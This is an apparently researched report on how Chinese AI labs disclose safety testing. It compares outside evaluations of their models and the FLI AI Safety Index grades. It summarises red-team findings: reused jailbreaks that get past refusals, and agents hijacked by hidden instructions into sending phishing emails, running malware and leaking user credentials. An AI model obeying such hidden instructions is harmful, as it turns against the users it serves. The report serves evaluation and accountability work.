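Two models in the table, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, come from the Stanford study by Meinhardt and colleagues, who recorded benchmark results but no safety section for either.

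| Model | Date | Safety section | Domains tested | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first report | January 2025 | No | None reported | None |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | Harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy, security | None |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
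| DeepSeek R1, *Nature* version | September 2025 | Yes | Harmful requests, discrimination, jailbreaks, 50 languages | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | No | None reported | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | No, according to outside researchers | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | No results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards | None in those three areas | None reported |
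| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | No | Hacking ability only | Two universities and several security firms, for finding software flaws |

The companies have not become steadily more open. Moonshot published less for K2.5 than for K2, and DeepSeek published less for V3.2 than for R1 a few months earlier. Z.ai published more than before, but only on hacking ability, which is also a selling point for a model it markets to security teams.

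Public test results for a model can also come from a competitor or a government. Z.ai's model card reports that Kimi K3 completed 70 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in six hours and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max completed 26. It also gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 83.3 percent on CyberGym, just below GLM-5.3's 84.5 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how government testers examined K3's hacking skills while its weights were still unpublished. Such results help customers and defenders, but they are not evidence that Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek ran similar tests themselves.

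### What a missing safety section shows

A company may test a model but keep the results private because, for example, publishing bad results could put off customers or help attackers find weak points.

CAICT has run safety tests that do not appear in the developers' own release reports. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. It rated two models high risk and nine medium risk. CAICT also tested R1 with the fintech company Ant Group and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

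Silence is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the company would have been to publish. Suppose u is the chance, before anyone looks at the report, that a lab ran no safety tests. Let p be the chance that a lab which did run them would publish. If the report has no safety section, the chance that the lab ran no tests becomes

u / (u + (1 − u) × (1 − p)).

In a hypothetical case, there is a 50 percent chance that a lab ran no safety tests, before considering whether it published any. If labs that test publish their results 90 percent of the time, a lab's not publishing raises that chance to 91 percent. If they publish only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to 56 percent. The same omission can therefore mean different things at different companies. Moonshot had published tests for K2, so the lack of published tests for K2.5 is stronger evidence that it ran none than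 the same omission would be at a company that never publishes. DeepSeek's case is less clear, because it had already released R1 without a safety report and published one later.

Dated records would settle the question better than probabilities. A lab could show when it ran each test, on which version of the model, and who saw the results before release. An outside tester could confirm that it had access before then. Evidence that a result led the lab to change the model or delay its release would be stronger still. Z.ai's two-week delay comes closest, but the company has not published enough to show which findings prompted it.

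Evidence that a lab did not run safety tests would also have to come from inside the lab, such as an employee's account of a launch without them or a planning document showing that the company had cancelled them. To support the scarcity claim, the evidence would have to show that a lack of chips was the reason.

### What publication costs

Once a lab has its safety test results, publishing them takes almost no compute. Someone has to write the report, check the figures and remove details that would help an attacker. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 ran to 12 pages, and a few people could probably write something similar in a week or two if the tests were finished. A lab might want to run new comparisons with rival models, as DeepSeek did, but it could publish without them.

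A chip shortage can explain a missing safety section only if it stopped the lab from running the tests, which is unlikely because the standard tests take little compute. Nor can a shortage explain why a lab would withhold results it already had.

The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial secrets. A company with such concerns could still publish which subjects it tested, the dates, the names of outside testers and whether the model stayed below the company's thresholds. This would fit on one page of a model card and would not require disclosing any test questions about weapons.

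## What outside testers found in the models

Developers choose which of their own test results to publish, but anyone with access to a model can test it. Between September 2025 and September 2026, American and British government testers, two nonprofits, two Chinese organisations and an American competitor published results on Chinese models. Several models refused openly harmful requests, but simple attacks often got past the refusals. Some Chinese models did much better than others, and those differences are more relevant to how compute scarcity affects safety practice than the gap with American models is.

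Outside testing also corrects for a developer's choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities, but not its safeguards. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its technical report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance, the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A developer could similarly make its model look safer than it is by choosing easy safety tests.

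### The baseline: DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Thirteen of its 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the others included tests of jailbreaks, agent hijacking and political content.

CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so its other two models presumably did no better.

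Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. This ratio does not measure how often attacks succeed. It would be the same if the American agents fell for 0.5 percent of attacks and DeepSeek's for 6 percent, or if the figures were 5 percent and 60 percent.

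CAISI is not a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. But CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 included several results that favoured the Chinese model, which makes it less likely that it designs its tests to make Chinese models look bad.

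The political results suggest that the labs' models share a tendency to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points, close to the rate for DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English the figure was 7 percent. The developers may have trained this behaviour deliberately, or the models may have absorbed some of it from Chinese text. CAISI reported no test of Kimi K2 Thinking's safeguards against misuse.

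### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, were much more mixed. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Refusals matter more when a model has stronger hacking skills, because its help is more useful to an attacker.

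GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests, with or without a public jailbreak. Each request had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's responses, so an attacker would often have gained nothing by using it.

The model behaved quite differently as an agent. CAISI gave it 10 of ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks, and it refused none. This is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6 percent chance of refusing none of the 10. Frequent refusals are therefore unlikely, but occasional ones are possible.

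The wording of the requests probably explains much of this contrast. A request for an exploit need not mention a victim, and security teams also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not openly malicious. Training a model to refuse all exploit work would also stop defenders from using it for that work.

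GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless recipe would score as badly as a working one. The test therefore measures willingness to help, while the danger also depends on what the model knows.

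GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. When a program searched for new attacks designed for GLM-5.2, the model appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated search is a better test of how the model would fare against a determined attacker, because developers can train models against public attacks.

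CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 with its weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Those checks make a serious fault unlikely, but they would not reveal a small change in how often the model refuses requests.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, got a worse result for the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

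SaferAI's hacking result fits CAISI's if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious language. The biology results agree less well. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive questions less often than its Chinese rivals did, which implies that it refused some of them. The two organisations probably asked different questions.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated company network

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. They gave no refusal rate and did not compare its safeguards with those of other models.

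K3 was more skilled than GLM-5.2, scoring 32 percent on ExploitBench compared with 24 percent. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent earlier that month, so repeat measurements can differ by a few points, but K3's lead was eight points.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its 10 attempts. The two most reliable American models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10.

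One success in 10 attempts is weak evidence of how reliable K3 is, because its true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But that success was enough for the institutes to conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that an attack route existed.

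It is also hard to know why a model gets stuck. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model may stop because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it cannot sustain a plan over a long task. If K3 mainly has trouble with long plans, its weaker results may not come from distilling a model whose filters blocked attacks.

The institutes tested the American models without their filters, but did not say whether Moonshot's filters were active when they tested K3. If they were, the result is a failure of Moonshot's service. Otherwise, it concerns only the refusals trained into the model. The institutes did say that K3's hosting limited which tests they could run.

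### Simple attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own developer service. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request.

Three attacks that needed little skill then succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field. They took the testers about 15 minutes, 45 minutes and two and a half hours. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This is worse for safety than the result for GLM-5.2, whose responses often became less detailed under CAISI's jailbreaks.

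The 15-minute attack used a jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, that someone had shared on social media. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have checked for this with its 1,120 safety questions for about $8, and training the model to resist one known jailbreak would have taken little compute. A lack of chips is therefore a poor explanation for this weakness. DeepSeek may not have looked for it, or may have known about it and put other work first.

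Struppek and colleagues did not test any other developer's model in the same way, so their figures cannot show how much worse DeepSeek is than its rivals. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI has also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither company faces the American chip controls.

Z.ai said it had added safeguards to its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own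 assessment, published on 17 September.

Anthropic sells a competing model and chose which attacks to run, so its comparison with Claude needs independent confirmation. It also had much more experience defending Claude against attacks its staff knew about. The result for GLM-5.3 is easier to believe because it resembles what FAR.AI found at DeepSeek. The wide range, 64 to 100 percent, suggests that some of Z.ai's training made a difference.

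### What Chinese evaluators found

Chinese testers have reported similar weaknesses. In November 2025 CAICT published the full results of its tests on 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, 11 of which it had rated medium or high risk, according to AI Safety in China.

CAICT tested whether people without expertise could get a model to write attack code from a description. The testers obtained working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time against more advanced jailbreaks. They resisted 53.7 percent of the time when testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version.

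These results matter because CAICT works closely with Chinese industry and has no obvious reason to make its models look bad. They also come from a different kind of test than CAISI's, which found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests made in a single question. CAICT tested models from the previous year and looked at whether the code worked. The published summary does not break down the results by company, so it cannot show whether Alibaba's models did better than those of the two startups.

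Neither CAICT's tests nor its accompanying report covered chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Since February 2026, its safety benchmark has also covered deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI. If CAICT publishes results for named companies, outsiders could compare Chinese labs on these risks without depending on an American tester.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and foreign models. For each type of danger, it calculates a risk index from a model's capability and how safely the model behaves. A more capable model can therefore have a higher index even if its safeguards are no worse.

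*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers results to the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. Models trained to reason before answering were far more capable than the others but only about as safe, so they posed a greater risk.

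The monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI announced this in May in its newsletter, which Wagner and Lindblad write. In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two announcements are compatible, since fast gains in capability can outweigh better safeguards. But Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, and a change of method could account for part of the rise.

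Testers can count how often a model answers a harmful question, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a future model would resist its developer's control. They use substitutes, such as testing whether a model deceives people in artificial situations. A lack of progress on these loss-of-control tests is a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence about real accidents than a jailbreak rate is about misuse.

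### Bare weights and filtered services

The testers ran the models under different conditions, which is the biggest problem in comparing these results. CAISI downloaded the weights of the three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that their developers use on their own services. It ran the American models through their providers' services and left the providers' filters on in the tests of safeguards and hijacking.

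| Test | How testers reached the Chinese model | Filters on the Chinese model | Filters on the American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, refusals and hijacking (July 2026) | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers | None | On |
| GLM-5.2, ability (July 2026) | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers | None | Off |
| Kimi K3, hacking (July 2026) | Not stated; weights not yet public | Not stated | Off |
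| DeepSeek V4 Pro, jailbreaks (May 2026) | DeepSeek's service for developers | Any that DeepSeek applies to the service | No American models |

Filters can create a large gap between two models that developers have trained equally well. A harmful request has to get past the model's own refusals and then past the filters. If the two work independently,

share the service answers = share the model answers × share the filters miss.

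Suppose two models each answer 40 percent of jailbroken requests, and one developer adds a filter that misses a tenth of those requests. That developer's service would answer 4 percent. A tester who compares the service with the other developer's weights, run without a filter, would find a tenfold difference even though both models refuse equally often.

DeepSeek's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much filters might have changed the 2025 jailbreak result. In its safety report on R1, DeepSeek reported that its risk-control system cut unsafe answers to jailbroken requests from about 86 percent to about 4 percent. If CAISI ran R1-0528 without that system, as it ran the Chinese models without filters in 2026, the same proportional reduction would bring the 94 percent below 5 percent, lower than the American figure. The real reduction could have been smaller, because DeepSeek used its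 own test questions and CAISI may have used a different jailbreak.

CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Its comparison is therefore not evidence of how safe those services are for an ordinary user. It also doesn't establish that American developers train their models to refuse better, since the filters may account for much of the difference. This second limit matters for the scarcity claim, which concerns how much effort the labs put into safety. The gap partly reflects a decision to publish weights, which companies with ample compute also make.

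CAISI could easily separate the two effects. It already used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off to measure their hacking skills. Running the 30 hacking requests and the biology questions on those versions would show how often the American models refuse without filters. CAISI could also report separate results for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. It included gpt-oss in 2025, but its announcement combines the American models' jailbreak results into one figure.

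CAISI's findings about the downloaded models hold despite the missing filters. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers gets the same refusals that CAISI measured, unless it adds protections. A criminal faces at most those refusals and can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It tried only prompts, and altering the weights would be easier still.

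Filters do not explain FAR.AI's result either, because FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's own service. Nearly every attack got past any filters DeepSeek had running there. DeepSeek might screen its consumer app more strictly than its developer service, so the result may not apply to the app.

American filters can fail too. UK AISI's expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. That test used expert attackers, while FAR.AI needed only 15 minutes and a jailbreak from social media. OpenAI could also change its safeguards after the test. DeepSeek can do the same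 on its own service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Differences among the Chinese models

Comparing Chinese models with one another avoids most of these problems. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without filters, and all three come from startups that are short of chips. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, and it appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The chip shortage alone cannot explain these differences, because all three companies share it.

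Z.ai's lead may have other causes. It released GLM-5.2 about two months after DeepSeek released V4, so it had more time to learn from published attacks. Z.ai may also have more compute than the others, given its reported one-gigawatt data centre. CAISI's sample is also small. In a test with 30 requests, one more refusal changes the score by more than three percentage points, so minor differences between models could be due to chance.

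A Chinese startup built a model that withstood every public hijacking attack in CAISI's test. It did so while chips were still scarce, so an end to the shortage cannot explain the improvement since 2025.

DeepSeek's results show less progress. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test, and eight months later at least 98 percent of FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro succeeded. The testers used different questions and jailbreaks, so the small increase is not meaningful. But if DeepSeek had greatly improved its models' resistance to simple attacks, FAR.AI would probably have found a much lower figure. DeepSeek had roughly doubled its staff by then, but its models had not become noticeably harder to jailbreak.

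It is unclear whether Z.ai's safeguards changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks in July, and Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time in September. Z.ai may have weakened the model's refusals when it trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, or Anthropic may have used attacks that would also have worked on GLM-5.2. Both models' weights are public, so a tester could find out by running the same attacks on each.

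Concordia AI's monitor compares more companies, including some with more compute. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that the risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has its own cloud and chips, but its models followed the same pattern as those of the two startups. The biology index for Hunyuan, the models made by the technology giant Tencent, rose steeply.

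If a lack of compute were the main cause of weak safeguards, Alibaba and Tencent should have done better than DeepSeek and MiniMax. The monitor's results do not fit that prediction well, but they are not decisive, because the index also rises with capability. A company with more compute can train a more capable model, which may raise its risk score even if it also spends more on safety. Comparing the safety scores alone would be more useful.

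The American models in the monitor also varied. The GPT and Claude models kept low risk scores throughout, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply. So companies with access to the best chips can have quite different safety records.

Of the test results, the split that the monitor found in early 2026 best fits the scarcity claim. Research on loss of control can take far more compute than refusal training, so a lab short of chips might improve refusals and neglect loss of control. But Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs hardly consider loss of control at all, which would produce the same split at any level of compute. The monitor also covers American models, and if their scores on loss of control stagnated too, the explanation need not involve a shortage specific to China.

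No published test directly compares refusals by Alibaba's models and the three startups' models under the same conditions. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 named DeepSeek and Moonshot models in its safeguard set-up but no Qwen model, and CAICT's figures combine the companies. An outside group could download a recent Qwen model and run it alongside GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, using the same requests and no filters. If Qwen refused no more often than the startups' models, Alibaba's better supply of chips would not have led to better refusals.

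## Safety scorecards that grade the companies

A safety scorecard grades a whole company, including its plans for severe risks, its whistleblower protections and what it tells the public, whereas outside testers examined one model at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside six Western companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to pressure companies through their reputations. The three Chinese companies did badly in the latest edition, but their grades depend heavily on what they have published.

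### How the institute sets the grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, privacy, labels on AI-generated content, past incidents, military use |
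| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for keeping control of much more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Public documents, international commitments, positions on AI laws |

Most of the evidence comes from public material such as model cards, research papers and news reports. The institute also emails each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Nearly half were about whistleblowing, and others covered information that companies rarely publish, such as how much access they gave outside testers.

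Seven reviewers graded the Summer 2026 edition. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. They decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and takes two averages:

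domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades / number of reviewers

overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6.

Each letter grade covers a range of scores. In the published results, a score from 0.7 to just under 1.0 is a D-, and anything lower is an F.

The institute chose the companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance from April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and a requirement to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top 10. Moonshot, the startup with the clearest shortage of serving chips, is not among the nine, so the index provides no evidence about it.

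### The grades in 2025 and 2026

No company scored above a C+ in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The previous edition, published in December 2025, had no failing overall grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
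| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba are effectively tied. If xAI had scored 0.3 higher in a single domain (the difference between a D and a D+), its overall score would have risen by 0.05, enough to pass with a D-.

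The domain grades show where the Chinese companies lost ground. Each cell gives the Winter 2025 grade first.

| Domain | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D, then F | D, then F | D+, then F |
| Current harms | D+, then C- | D+, then D- | D, then C- |
| Safety frameworks | F, then D- | F, then F | D-, then D- |
| Existential safety | F, then F | F, then F | F, then F |
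| Governance and accountability | D+, then D- | D, then F | D, then F |
| Information sharing | D+, then D | C-, then D- | C-, then D |

Alibaba and Z.ai scored better on current harms, the domain that depends most on how their models behave. Their overall scores fell because they did worse in risk assessment, governance and information sharing. DeepSeek's grades fell in every domain it had previously passed.

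The two editions are not fully comparable. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and the panel lost two members and gained one. The institute also assessed newer models, including DeepSeek's V4 in 2026 after R1 in 2025. DeepSeek had published a safety report on R1, but the evidence sheets for V4 list no tests of dangerous abilities. This difference may account for part of DeepSeek's fall in risk assessment.

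### How far the grades depend on disclosure

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For the risk assessment domain, its staff searched each company's documents for tests on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deception and manipulation. They recorded "Not Mentioned" in every category for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. A company that ran all these tests without disclosing them would have received the same entries.

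Reviewers then had to assign grades despite this missing information. On the institute's scale, an F in risk assessment means that the company has made no credible assessment and leaves serious harm uncontrolled. This is a much stronger judgment than "no published results," but the scale has no separate grade for missing evidence. In governance, the reviewers disagreed about how to handle the lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted that neither had any reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

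A company can fill such gaps by answering the survey, without publishing a new document of its own, although the institute prints the answers in an appendix to its report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, and they ranked in the bottom four places. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not answered the 2025 survey either.

Two companies changed whether they answered the survey between editions. Meta skipped it in 2025 and answered in 2026, and its information-sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+. xAI did the opposite, and its grade fell from a C to a D. Answering the survey is one of the 10 indicators in that domain, so the grade depends partly on whether a company responds. But Meta had also published a much fuller safety report, so its grade might have risen anyway. Companies that care little about safety might also be less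 likely to answer, so not answering and weak safety practice could go together without one causing the other.

A company with bad news to report has little reason to fill in the survey, because an honest answer may not earn a better grade than no answer. In 2025, reviewers praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their findings uncensored. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. Its risk assessment grade fell from a D+ to an F, the same grade as Alibaba, which had not answered the survey.

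### DeepSeek's average without the documents

One way to estimate the effect of disclosure is to remove the domains that rest mainly on published documents and average the rest. The Winter 2025 edition gives exact scores for every domain, so it is the better one to use. In the table's order, DeepSeek's scores lead to its published average:

(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.55 + 0.00 + 1.14 + 1.74) / 6 = 1.02.

Safety frameworks and information sharing depend most clearly on documents. Removing both and giving the other four domains equal weight leaves

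(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.00 + 1.14) / 4 = 0.95.

DeepSeek's average falls from a D to a D- because information sharing was its best domain. Reviewers had given the company credit for helping to write China's national AI safety standards.

However, documents also matter in three of the remaining domains. Reviewers judged risk assessment largely from model cards, governance from whistleblowing policies, and existential safety from published strategies and research. On a stricter view, only the current harms domain measures conduct directly. In that domain, DeepSeek scored 1.67, compared with 1.77 for OpenAI and 2.43 for Anthropic. DeepSeek trails Anthropic by 0.76 points there, compared with 1.65 overall.

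The Summer 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, which allow a rough check. In current harms, DeepSeek's D- is at least 1.7 points below Anthropic's B-, not far from the overall gap of 2.19. Alibaba's C- is 0.7 to 1.3 points below Anthropic's grade, against an overall gap of 1.79. Poor disclosure therefore explains more of Alibaba's low grade in 2026 than of DeepSeek's. Even the current harms domain is not a pure test of conduct, since it includes privacy policies and military contracts as well as benchmarks.

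### Where other rankings agree and differ

The institute's staff gave reviewers four sets of benchmark results, which rank the companies' models quite differently from the final grades. Stanford's HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms. Its AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM combines truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other traits. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six tests, including tests of lying under pressure and resistance to attacks on agents. None of the four includes results for Meta.

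| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

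Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, although both companies received a D- overall. Google DeepMind's model did worse than theirs on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. The results match the index at the bottom of the list, where Mistral is last on all four benchmarks and DeepSeek is near the bottom on most.

A high benchmark score can also hide a weakness. Z.ai's model scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances safety with helpfulness. A model that refuses too readily would do well on AIR-Bench and badly on XSTest. DeepSeek's model refused no dangerous virology questions, judging by its figure on the dashboard, and Alibaba's and Google DeepMind's models refused almost none. The benchmarks also tested slightly different model versions from those in the risk assessment sheets, such as GLM-5.1 instead of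 GLM-5.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that also tested GLM-5.2, ranks companies' public safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. The institute found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, so these companies can earn little credit under SaferAI's method, however many tests they run. The index's panel grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two on a company is not independent confirmation.

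Concordia AI's risk monitor is a more independent check because it tests models. Its results for the GPT, Claude and Grok models broadly match the index. CAISI's biology tests put Z.ai ahead of DeepSeek, as the index does.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the index reflects how Western companies approach safety. Five of the 10 information-sharing indicators concern the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's survey and its own statement on superintelligence. A Chinese company could cooperate closely with its own regulator and still score nothing on these five. In 2025 the institute responded by adding a briefing on Chinese law, which separates binding rules from voluntary standards, drafts and policy statements. The briefing suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary pledges because their regulators expect other things of them.

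Reviewers have since treated domestic regulation as both a strength and a weakness. In 2025 they commended Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, as the law requires. The 2026 evidence sheets credit all three companies with watermarks because a national standard requires them, but cite no test of each company's compliance. The institute also says that the three companies' ratings largely reflect regulation rather than their own leadership. It calls leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity."

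Language could put Chinese companies at a further disadvantage. The institute used the same search method for every company, but a search that relies on English model cards could miss Chinese government tests, which the developers often leave out of their release reports. The evidence sheets do draw on some Chinese sources, including one that made Z.ai look worse, an official notice that its chatbot had collected more data than users had authorised.

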